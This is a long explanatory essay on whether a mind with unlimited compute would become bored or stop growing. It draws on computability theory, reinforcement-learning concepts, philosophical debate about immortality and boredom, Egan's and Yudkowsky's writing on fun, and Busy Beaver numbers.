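# Would a mind with unlimited compute get bored or stop growing?

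## What the question means: compute, boredom, stagnation and richness

Compute is the number of calculating steps that a mind or machine can carry out. A mind with unlimited compute is an imaginary intelligence that can carry out as many steps as any task needs. The idea appears in fiction, mathematics and research on artificial intelligence (AI), and in each it raises the question of whether such a mind would run out of things to learn, lose interest in its surroundings, or keep growing.

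The simplest reason to expect boredom or stagnation is that problems keep people busy because solving them takes work, and a mind that can calculate anything calculable seems to have no such work left to do. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the writer finds it hard to imagine a computer at the end of time bothering with mathematics or physics, and guesses that it would ponder where it came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, took up a more exact version of the question in an essay on *fun theory*. He wanted to show that infinite time leaves room for infinite fun, and that each further increment of fun need not require exponentially more computing power.

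How much remains to be done depends first on what "unlimited" covers.

### Three readings of "unlimited compute"

Unlimited compute usually means that a mind can carry out any finite number of steps without using time or resources, and that nothing else changes. For example, the rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win, but a beginner can know all the rules without knowing the answer. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10^60 steps. A mind with unlimited compute could complete them and learn the answer, which no real computer could do.

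Philosophers call a mind logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of what it knows. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought it a fallacy to assume that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". A mind with unlimited compute would come close to doing this. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can answer this by checking every string of that length, about 2^n of them if the symbols are zeros and ones. For n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a real computer finished, but a mind with unlimited compute could finish for any n. It still could not learn in this way whether a statement has a proof of *any* length, because a search that finds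 no proof of up to a million symbols leaves open a longer one.

A more generous reading adds unlimited memory, because calculation needs somewhere to store its results. A machine with limited memory has a limited number of states, just as a six-digit mileage counter in an old car returns to zero after 999,999. With n on-off memory cells, the machine has only 2^n possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^n steps. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence for ever, and faster computation only makes it start repeating sooner.

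The standard model of computation removes this ceiling. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, and its rules determine what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that the model is idealised in two ways: the tape never runs out, and the machine has unlimited time. Some functions it can compute would in practice need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can compute anything a definite procedure can.

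The most generous reading of "unlimited compute" also includes answers to questions that no program can settle. One such question is whether a given program will ever finish. If it does finish, waiting long enough will show that, but waiting can never show that it will run forever. Turing's work led to a proof that no general method can answer this question. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any program stops on a given input. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would then stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

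Mathematicians nevertheless study imaginary machines that get past this limit. Turing described an oracle machine, which can look up answers to an uncomputable question. An accelerating machine does each step in half the time of the previous one, so it completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Both require more than an endless tape and any finite number of steps.

None of these powers supplies a missing measurement. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses the weather as an example. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow exponentially, and after about ten days a simulation is less accurate than a guess based on the local climate record. If errors doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead would require measurements roughly a thousand times more precise. A reader of the essay objected that people cope with weather largely by preparing for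 whatever comes, so intelligence can be useful where prediction fails. Even so, if a fact about the world does not follow from what a mind already knows, the mind can learn it only through observation, however much it can compute.

### Agents, environments and goals

What a mind can work out is separate from what it does with the answers, and the usual vocabulary for the latter comes from machine learning. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe an agent that receives perceptions and chooses actions, and an environment that receives the actions and sends back perceptions. Each perception includes a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, which would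 have no practical consequence.

One of their examples is a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the tosses and payouts are the environment, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, an attentive player will notice after a while and change the guess.

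A utility function plays a similar role to reward but is internal to the agent. It gives every possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, whether or not the agent receives a signal that the outcome has happened. A terminal goal is one an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it wants because it serves something else. A student who loves chemistry and a student who learns it only to get into medical school may work through the same textbook, but the second is more likely to stop studying it after the entrance exam.

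Learning also competes with using what one has learned. An agent can explore, trying options to find out about them, or exploit, taking the best option it knows. In an illustration from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round and stays with it. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second about 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent did better depends on how much weight later rewards carry. If each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and the long exploration was a mistake. Faster calculation would not change that weight, because it is part of the agent's goal.

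### Boredom and stagnation

Boredom usually means a feeling. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, describe it as an unpleasant signal that one's mental engagement has left a "Goldilocks" zone between too little and too much. On their account, a creature capable of boredom must have a desired level of engagement, keep track of its actual level and compare the two. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* treats boredom as a push to leave surroundings that offer little information, which keeps people from getting stuck. The review *Boredom and curiosity* likens boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular food.

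An agent can be pushed to seek something new without feeling bored. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes an artificial agent with an internal model that predicts what will happen next. The squared prediction error feeds into a quantity labelled curiosity. In familiar territory the error approaches zero, and the paper calls this boredom. Boredom in this sense is a number that can steer the agent elsewhere, and the agent need not feel anything for that to happen. Whether a machine could also feel bored is an open question, and Elpidorou (2021), in *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, thinks it foolish to ignore the possibility. He and Danckert expect that a robot capable of boredom would be a less efficient worker but a more independent learner.

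A lasting preference for novelty also differs from boredom. The preference is part of what an agent wants, whereas boredom comes and goes with circumstances. Danckert and Elpidorou give several reasons for distinguishing the two. Familiar things such as regular family meals can still be meaningful, while a foreign language may be entirely new to a listener and mean nothing. Novelty also doesn't always relieve boredom, and an unbroken stream of it can become tedious.

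A mind stagnates when it stops improving in what it knows or can do, however busy it is. Researchers who build curious machines know this from the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent earns reward for every observation that surprises it, and it finds a television showing random static. No frame helps it predict the next, so the static keeps surprising it, and it may keep watching forever without learning anything. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes how the field responded by moving the reward from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". A person would probably walk away from the static much sooner, since on Danckert and Elpidorou's account both monotony and pure disorder become boring if they last.

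A mind can also stagnate without being bored. An amateur pianist might play the same dozen pieces every evening, no better than ten years ago, and enjoy every minute. Danckert and Elpidorou, arguing against novelty as the whole explanation of boredom, note that familiar activities tend not to bore people when they are completely absorbing. The pianist's enjoyment is not evidence of progress, and a bored pianist might still have been able to improve.

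### What counts as something left to learn

A growing mind needs more than newness, since random static is always new but has no pattern to learn. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a view from cognitive science that people find quickly reducing their uncertainty more rewarding than uncertainty itself. An environment's richness for a given mind is how much it still offers that is both new to that mind and learnable by it. An environment is open-ended if it can keep offering such material without a fixed end.

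Kolmogorov complexity helps show what "learnable" excludes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine (one that can run every other machine's program) print x. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. A mind can learn little from either, since it grasps the zeros at once and can only memorise the random string, so high complexity is not the same as richness. The measure also ignores how long the program runs, and no program can compute it for every string. A mind with unlimited compute could therefore keep finding shorter programs without a general way to tell when it had reached the shortest. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence uses this measure to give simpler environments more weight.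 The agent that scores highest on their definition is AIXI, an uncomputable ideal that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* uses the term "brute facts" for truths that, like the random string, have no description shorter than themselves. Many of the best moves in chess endgames are brute facts. A long enough calculation shows that the move is best, and there is no further reason to understand. A mind with unlimited compute could collect any number of such facts, but it is doubtful that this would be growth, since they do not help with the next case.

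Richness also depends on the mind. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky says that group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is easier to invent after solving a Rubik's Cube, and suggests that some insights need a larger or better-designed brain. More compute therefore uses up the easy material faster, but it may also bring within reach material that was too hard before.

### The richness claim and the motivation claim

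The richness claim is that intelligence can keep growing only in an environment that never runs out of new things to learn. Mathematics is the main candidate. The essay *an advent of thought* classes problems such as proving a typical conjecture or coming up with special relativity as finite, and mathematics as a whole, writing novels and cooking mushroom pies as infinite. One reader agreed in a comment that the supply of concepts and thinking strategies is endless, but thought a single finite learning algorithm could find them all. The two positions are compatible if growth means an increase in what a mind knows and can do, because that can continue even if its method of learning stays fixed.

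The motivation claim is that a mind's goals, not its capacity, determine what it pursues. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they imagine an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes, and argue that it would not tire of them by default because not every possible mind gets bored. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they reject the idea that any sufficiently smart AI would inevitably value novelty and variety.

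Suppose a mind gets far more compute while its surroundings stay the same. If the richness claim is right, it will learn faster, then stop once it has learned all it can from those surroundings. In the coin game this happens soon, because more calculation adds nothing once the player knows the bias of the coins. If the surroundings include an open-ended subject, the mind may never run out of things to learn. If the motivation claim is right, the mind will pursue the same things as before, but do it better. A player who wants dollars will keep guessing "one" for as long as the game pays, while a player who wants to understand things will look for another game.

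Both claims can be true, because the richness claim is about what growth requires, while the motivation claim is about what a mind chooses. Legg and Hutter describe an environment full of intricate structure where the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. There is plenty to learn, but an agent that wants only reward has no reason to learn it, because doing nothing is already a perfect policy. From outside, such an agent could look just like one that had learned everything there was to learn, so an observer can't identify the cause of stagnation from the stagnation alone. A mind that kept improving in an environment where it had nothing left to learn would count against the richness claim. If a group of minds with different goals all turned to the same pursuits merely because they had become more capable, that would count against the motivation claim.

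## Elina Makropulos and Peer: two endless lives in fiction

Writers of fiction have imagined endless lives in enough detail for philosophers to argue about them. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, lives for more than three centuries and becomes so bored that she chooses to die. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), is a human mind running as software who is completely satisfied carving hundreds of thousands of table legs. Neither of them is still learning, and running out of things to learn doesn't explain either case very well.

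### Williams's argument from Elina Makropulos

Elina's father gives her an elixir that stops her ageing for as long as she takes it. According to the philosopher Bernard Williams in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), she is 42 when she first drinks it and 342 when the play takes place. By then she is indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the recipe while some older men protest. Williams thought that anyone who lived a human life for ever would end up in Elina's position, whatever their temperament, so that people are "lucky in having the chance to die".

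His argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of desire. Some desires are conditional on staying alive. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, give the example of oxygen, which people ordinarily want only in order to go on living. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to be alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up. Williams identified a person's character with these categorical desires.

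He then set two conditions that an endless life must meet before anyone has reason to choose it. The person who lives on must be me, and he thought the survival of my body was enough for that. The future life must also be suitably related to the aims I have now. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, point out that the second condition concerns character, not identity. If I survived as someone whose aims meant nothing to me, I would have no reason to look forward to that person's life.

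Williams concluded that Elina has no reason now to choose to live for ever, whether or not her character changes. If it stays the same, only a limited range of activities can make sense to her, and in endless time she will get through all of them. Her categorical desires will be satisfied or worn out, and she will be bored. If her character changes, new desires will keep boredom away, but they will belong to somebody whose life she now has no reason to want.

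Williams called boredom "a reaction almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of a person's relation to her surroundings. If he is right, a drug that removed the unpleasant feeling would leave that poverty unchanged.

He also considered people who would fill eternity with intense intellectual enquiry, much as a mind with unlimited compute might. He doubted that enquiry would fulfil someone who could do nothing else, and thought a person wholly absorbed in it would lose the self that was supposed to live on. In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of a 1994 essay, Fischer (2016) answers that people who lose themselves in an activity merely stop thinking about themselves, and that the experiences are still theirs.

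### Where the replies to Williams apply

Williams's treatment of change is open to doubt even for ordinary lives. Fischer imagines someone who thrives in Manhattan and expects to prefer warmth and quiet in old age, but doesn't regard that later life as worse than death. Fischer thinks it matters how the change happens. A person can look forward to having a different character if it develops through reflection on experience, but not if it results from brainwashing. Pereira and Timmerman add the philosopher David Benatar's objection that Williams's reasoning seems to leave small children without a reason to grow up, since they have none of the categorical desires of the adults they will become.

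The same survey gives a case by Jeff McMahan that suggests the opposite. A twenty-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a cure, which will give her about sixty happy years but also change her personality. She will hate the sports she likes now, lose touch with her friends and make plans she would find bizarre today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate. Marya Schechtman has argued that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, so a gradual change may be no easier to accept. If she is right, growth itself raises the same difficulty, since a mind that kept learning for a million years would presumably come to care about things that mean nothing to it now. A mind that wanted above all to keep its present character would then have a reason to stop growing.

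Other critics deny that a fixed character must tire of everything. Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Somebody who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that she can overcome a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and have no wish to climb it again. But Fischer expects never to tire of Bach's second partita for solo violin, as long as he does not hear it all day. He also asks why an endless life should have to be absorbing at every moment, when nobody demands that of an ordinary one.

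Fischer's argument is a good answer to the claim that boredom is inevitable, but it does little to show that an immortal would keep growing. A listener may hear something new in the partita the fiftieth time, but the argument requires only that the pleasure return. An immortal who rotated through a few hundred repeatable pleasures, with enough time between repeats, could be content forever and learn nothing, much like an amateur pianist who plays the same dozen pieces every evening.

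A supply of new material would help with both problems. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, whose argument Pereira and Timmerman summarise, imagine an immortal who sets out to read every novel. By the time she has finished the novels that existed when she began, people will have written more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that someone who had seen billions of great pictures would find that the next one, though new, no longer engaged them in a fresh way. Kagan may be right about some people, but for his claim to hold for everyone, there would have to be a law that each further satisfaction matters less until it doesn't matter at all, and Pereira and Timmerman find no principle that would determine how quickly this happens.

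Curiosity looks like the desire least likely to run out. Tanyi and Karlander draw on Neil Levy's point that people develop the tools for understanding new knowledge as they pursue it, so they cannot picture what a complete system of knowledge would be like, even if one exists. People therefore can't get bored by the prospect of finishing. Tanyi and Karlander think this argument works best for a patient interest in what will happen next, because someone driven to collect facts forever might end up with no character beyond that pursuit. They also concede that a desire can fade before it is satisfied, as when a collector gives up stamps with half the album empty, so someone could stop wanting knowledge even if there were always more to learn.

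Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, dispute the inference from repetition to a life not worth living. They distinguish situational boredom, the tedium of a particular repeated experience, from habitual boredom, a disaffection with life as a whole. An immortal might often feel the first without the second. Tanyi and Karlander object that this distinction concerns only how boredom feels. Williams thought Elina's trouble was that she had nothing left to live for, and that her boredom was evidence of this. The distinction therefore counts against the prediction that every immortal would feel as Elina did, but not against the claim that she would have run out of aims. Elpidorou's related objection, which appears in Post45's *Bored As Hell*, is that boredom is a passing signal that one wants to be engaged, so a bored person still has at least that desire.

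Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, argues that human memory decays, so immortals would enjoy things they had done long ago and forgotten. He adds that satisfied desires often return after a while, and that people would keep inventing new careers and pastimes. Christopher Belshaw similarly says that a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* would bore him only if he remembered the other nineteen. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a character describes fish that swim round a pool and greet a companion of a hundred years as a stranger. The post suggests that anyone who finds this absurd should consider how much memory eighty billion neurons can hold.

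Forgetting protects people from boredom but limits their growth. If a mind must lose one thing in order to learn another, it can have new experiences forever, but there is a ceiling on how much it knows at any one time. Roy Perrett found the prospect "nauseating", because a forgetful immortal either never reaches a given goal or has already reached it infinitely many times. Only more memory would raise that ceiling, but a mind with unlimited memory would never have to forget anything, so it would need some other defence against boredom. Bruckner's remark about human ingenuity is more relevant to such a mind, because new careers and pastimes would be new even to a mind that remembered everything.

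Elina had plenty of new things to study. Newton's physics, vaccination and the electric light all appeared during her three centuries. Williams would say that they could not all make sense to a woman of her character. That is probably true, but it means the limit was her character rather than her surroundings. Her story fits the motivation claim better than the richness claim, though fiction can only illustrate either claim.

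### Peer and the 162,329 table legs

Peer has made 162,329 table legs, which fill a warehouse next to his workshop. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He probably won't get there, because software he calls his exoself imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals, and the next one is overdue. Just before he took up woodwork, he read all the higher mathematics in the central library and contributed several new results to group theory. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he spent sixty-seven years on the structure and biochemistry of the human brain. Each pursuit engrossed him completely while it lasted.

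Peer is not bored, but he is not growing either, at least while he carves, because he learns nothing from leg number 162,329 that he had not learned from the ones before it. A person would have grown bored after a few dozen legs and looked for something else to do, but Peer's exoself has removed this link between ceasing to learn and moving on. He changes occupation only when a random process triggers the change, whether or not he is still learning.

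Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying, and in *Complex Novelty* he took it to suggest that once somebody has done a little group theory, written a few operas and understood consciousness, only table legs remain. Readers of the essay disputed that interpretation. One had thought the exoself was picking tasks of all kinds, and table legs happened to follow several harder ones. Another, who had adopted Peer's name, pointed out that Peer has endless processing time and believes until the last chapter that his computing resources are endless too. Peer also thinks an experience is worthless if somebody has had exactly the same one before, so changing interests at random is a sensible way to cover as many experiences as possible.

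If those readers are right, Peer left group theory because he stopped wanting it, not because he had run out of things to learn. His capacity was the same in the workshop as in the library, and only his goals had changed, as we would expect if the motivation claim is true. Another commenter was content to leave him making table legs, since a being that finds its greatest satisfaction in them has what it wants. On this view, Peer may still have stagnated, but stagnation need not be bad for the one who stagnates.

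### Yudkowsky's answer: learning uses up problems and opens new ones

Yudkowsky first tried to answer Egan in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). He looked for at least one kind of fun that could last for ever without switching off a mind's dislike of repetition, and chose solving complex new problems that break down into smaller ones. He thought this might fail if a very intelligent mind generalised so well that every problem looked the same, or if it saw its own workings so clearly that everything looked mechanical.

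Yudkowsky thought the second worry was easier to deal with. A woman named Carol who carried out the calculations of a superintelligence enjoying itself, one step at a time, would soon be bored, because she would see only the repetitive steps and none of the structure they add up to. Yudkowsky proposed that a mind able to inspect itself could exempt its lowest-level operations from boredom. People's brains already process images all day without anyone finding it tedious.

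The worry about generalising took more work to answer, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with the Rubik's Cube. Someone new to the cube has several deep things to discover. One is that a fixed sequence of turns can move a few pieces and put all the others back, so a solver can repair one part of the cube without spoiling the rest. Another is that some positions can't be reached by turning the faces. A quarter turn of one face cycles four corner pieces and, separately, four edge pieces. Cycling four pieces takes three swaps, so every quarter turn amounts to six swaps, an even number. No sequence of turns can therefore exchange only two pieces, because that would be a single swap, an odd number. As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on and off with a cube that turned out to be unsolvable because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly.

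Solving a second scrambled cube teaches much less than solving the first. An ordinary cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, and a person who solved one every second would need more than a trillion years to get through them. Yet anyone who has learned a general method can already solve them all, so the number of problems in an environment is a poor measure of its richness. A variant may add something new. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* had a cube with pictures on its faces, and found that a centre square sometimes ended up upside down and the old method could not fix it. Yudkowsky did not expect even a four-dimensional cube to teach him anything as fundamental as the first one had.

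In his words, learning "uses up fun", and a more intelligent mind uses it up faster. A person would see the four-dimensional puzzle as a new challenge, but a more intelligent mind may see at a glance that it is the old one again. If this were intelligence's only effect, smarter minds would get bored sooner, and Peer's best course would be to become so stupid that each table leg was a discovery. Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee cannot understand the cube at all. The problems worth a mind's time lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as the mind improves, some impossible problems become very difficult ones. He thought that more problems enter this range than leave it.

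To show how little growth he needed, Yudkowsky compared N² with 2^N. He did not define N, but it is natural to read it as the length, in binary digits, of the problem descriptions that a mind can handle. There are 2^N strings of that length, so the number of problems a mind can represent doubles with every added digit. He supposed that the number it would enjoy grows only as N².

| N | Enjoyable problems (N²) | Representable problems (2^N) | Enjoyable share |
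|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | all |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about 10% |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | about 0.04% |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 2 in a trillion |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 8 in 10^27 |

As N grows, the number of enjoyable problems keeps rising, even though their share of all problems falls almost to zero. At N = 100, a mind that solved one enjoyable problem a day would be busy for 27 years. At N = 1,000, it would have a million of them, enough for about 2,700 years. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could bear to stay at one level long enough to exhaust it.

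This depends on the problems taking time. With unlimited processing speed, a mind may finish 10,000 problems as quickly as one, and 2^100 problems in hardly more time. Both columns are finite at any fixed N, so a mind that stays at one level runs out of problems whichever formula is right. It can continue only if N keeps rising, with each added digit providing 2N + 1 more enjoyable problems. Unlimited processing speed does not raise N if N is limited by memory or by the mind's design.

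Some steps of Yudkowsky's argument are better supported than others. Simple arithmetic shows that representable problems multiply exponentially. The cube example suggests that similar problems share their lessons. He also remarks that group theory comes more easily to somebody who has solved a cube, which makes it plausible that some insights depend on earlier ones. But he used only one comparison, between apes and humans, to infer that enjoyable problems multiply as minds improve. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he said that this experience seemed to indicate exponential growth, but that he didn't have enough mathematics to demonstrate it. By 2008 he was assuming only N² growth, which is a weaker assumption but no better supported. He also thought that there was no highest level of intelligence, but put off explaining why.

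A commenter on *Complex Novelty* questioned that last assumption, suggesting that any mind capable of designing a universal computer can in principle understand every class of problem, so new classes might run out after a few million years. The commenter later allowed that a mind might add whole new faculties that open up new classes. The disagreement matters greatly for a mind with unlimited compute and memory, because it can already carry out any finite procedure. If understanding a problem means being able to work through it, such a mind can already understand every problem with a finite solution, and becoming cleverer opens up nothing new. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if understanding also requires concepts that a mind can lack and still get the right answer.

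He did consider that the supply of insights might run out. A mind could collect all the insights as deep as the one about impossible cubes, then the shallower ones, until only facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105 were left. He thought nobody could justifiably say that the list of deep insights was complete, and he took the Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence that no program can compute, as a hint that the list has no end. He called the hint inconclusive.

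In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that lasting fun requires both an endless supply of new problems and emotional involvement with them. He acknowledged that this assumes a mind that keeps part of the human emotional make-up, and that a drive to solve Rubik's Cubes is as arbitrary as a drive to eat.

### Arbitrary theorems and enjoyable repetition

The sharpest objection to *Complex Novelty* came from a reader who imagined people copying insights directly from one brain to another. People could then enjoy discovering only what was new to everyone, and the reader doubted that the universe holds enough natural problems, meaning ones nobody invented merely as a challenge. To this reader, solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" seemed no better than turning the nth table leg. Another reader feared that a mind would eventually see all problems as members of one class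 and find each new one as dull as the last.

The objection mixes two complaints. A mathematician may learn nothing from a theorem beyond the result itself, as with the product of 845 and 109, in which case the theorem is no richer than a table leg. Or the mathematician may learn a great deal from a theorem that still seems pointless because it improves nobody's life. Only the first complaint bears on whether a mind can keep growing. The second is about what the mind wants, and an endless supply of deep mathematics would not resolve it.

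Other readers thought Yudkowsky was unfair to repetition. One knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many archery bows and still enjoyed it. Another asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve at least four table legs, to make a table. Many people run or whittle without hoping to learn anything. These examples support Fischer by showing that people can be happy with little novelty, but they don't show that such people are still growing.

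A few readers argued that Peer could learn more from carving table legs than Yudkowsky allowed. One imagined that the 89,402nd piece of wood had something crawling in it, which would upset the carver's theory of table legs. Another pointed out that when chance is involved, each repetition can refine an estimate. This is true, and Peer could keep learning this way indefinitely, but the gains shrink so quickly that hardly anyone would call it growth. If he wants to know what proportion of his wood has knots, and about half of it does, his typical error after 162,329 pieces is about an eighth of a percentage point. To halve that error, he must carve nearly half a million more.

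*Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) tries to make the argument about the space of fun exact. It defines a function that is true if a mind x has fun with a string of information y, and false otherwise. For the function to be true, x must be able to turn y into knowledge. In addition, either x has never done so with that string before (novelty fun), or x enjoys the process whether or not the string is new (process fun). Euler knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many primes, but had process fun in proving it another way. A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun, while someone washing the dishes normally has neither kind.

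Fun is then endless if the function is true infinitely often, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove. They are still confident that enhanced minds would have enough fun because there are infinitely many strings, but that is weak support. The commenter who had adopted Peer's name offered a deliberately trivial proof of the same kind, in which a mind spends a year contemplating the number 1, then a year contemplating 2, and so on. Every year brings a new string, but the mind learns very little. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition also counts every accessible string as fun the first time a mind encounters it, although they say that many new things bore people. And since process fun depends only on what a mind enjoys, Peer's table legs qualify as long as his exoself doesn't change what he enjoys.

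So endless fun may be easy to guarantee and worth little. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher David Pearce, who expects technology to make boredom "neurochemically impossible". In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of interest from interestingness, the quality that makes something worth a mind's attention. He considers whether interestingness could run out even if the feeling never did. It might if the most important discoveries are limited in number, because a civilisation can discover evolution or atoms only once. In an earlier essay that Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote, Bostrom suggested that posthumans who found some challenges too easy "could take on more difficult challenges". But a more difficult problem, such as multiplying longer numbers, isn't necessarily more interesting.

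In Iain Banks's novel *Excession* (1996), a civilisation called the Culture is run by immensely intelligent machines called Minds. For amusement, they invent universes with different physical laws and explore them mathematically. These are not natural problems in the sense of Yudkowsky's critic, since the Minds devise them for their own entertainment. But a Mind that chooses the laws of a universe does not choose what follows from them, so it may still have something to discover. The serious drawback is that a Mind sometimes becomes so absorbed that it forgets the ordinary universe, where the machinery that keeps it running can still be destroyed.

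## Busy Beaver numbers: whether mathematics can be used up

Yudkowsky's hint that deep insights never run out came from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The player picks a number n and looks for the Turing machine with n internal states that runs longest before it stops. Each machine starts on a tape full of zeros and can write only zeros and ones, and machines that run forever don't count. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps the longest-running machine takes.

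The winner for two states follows these rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, switch to B | leave the 1, move left, switch to B |
| B | write 1, move left, switch to A | stop |

The machine starts in state A, moves right once, left three times and right again, and stops on its sixth step. Every other two-state machine that stops does so within six steps, so BB(2) is 6.

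### The known values

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó thought the four-state case looked hopeless, but Allen Brady published a solution in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this number is BB(5). A group of mostly amateurs, working together online, proved it in 2024.

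*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the value was found. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many are copies of each other with the states renamed, or differ only in rules they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789. General methods settled whether each machine stops for all but 13 of them, usually by finding a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never stops. The last 13 each needed a separate proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself. The proof-checking program Coq verified the whole argument.

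Nobody knows BB(6), and even its known lower bound is too large to write in ordinary notation. Mathematicians write 10↑↑8 for a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower can serve as the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second as the height of a third. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current record machine, which an anonymous contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than the third tower's value. On 30 October 2026, it was still unknown whether 608 six-state machines, up to equivalence, ever halt, down from 964 on 8 September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

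One of the machines that remain, Antihydra, is very hard to settle. Its behaviour follows a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If a number is even, the next is one and a half times as large. If it is odd, the next comes from tripling it, subtracting 1 and halving the result. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and Antihydra stops only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated chance of this below one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it won't happen, and the problem resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

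A mind with unlimited compute could run the record machine until it stops. It could also run Antihydra for as long as it liked, but if Antihydra never stops, the mind would need a proof to establish that, because no amount of watching would be enough.

### Why no program computes them all

No program can print BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine ever stops by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop, because no n-state machine that stops runs longer. This would answer the halting question for every machine, which Turing's argument rules out. Radó's machines all start on a blank tape, but that makes no difference, because a machine can begin by writing whatever input it needs, as a commenter on *Complex Novelty* observed.

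An upper limit on BB(n) would work just as well as the exact value. No program can compute an upper limit for every n either, so the Busy Beaver numbers eventually overtake any sequence a program can produce.

### Limited memory and the fate of thought in an expanding universe

The halting problem arises only because a Turing machine's tape has no end. A machine with fixed rules, limited memory and no new input must stop or start repeating itself, and with 10 bits of memory this happens within 1,024 steps. A second machine with a little more memory could predict everything the first will ever do by simulating it for 1,024 steps.

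A mind of this kind couldn't notice that it was looping. To remember having been in a state before, it would need something in memory that wasn't there the first time, and then it would be in a different state. If it felt bored at some point in the loop, it would feel exactly as bored each time it returned to that point. New input could break the loop, but the mind could still hold no more than 10 bits of knowledge at once.

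Physicists have argued about whether the real universe imposes such a limit. In *Time Without End* (1979), Freeman Dyson asked whether intelligent life could think forever with a finite store of energy. He assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling, and that a colder mind would think more slowly but use less energy per thought. In his model, the speed of thought is proportional to temperature, and the power used is proportional to temperature squared. A very cold mind has trouble getting rid of its waste heat, so Dyson proposed that it sleep for longer and longer periods.

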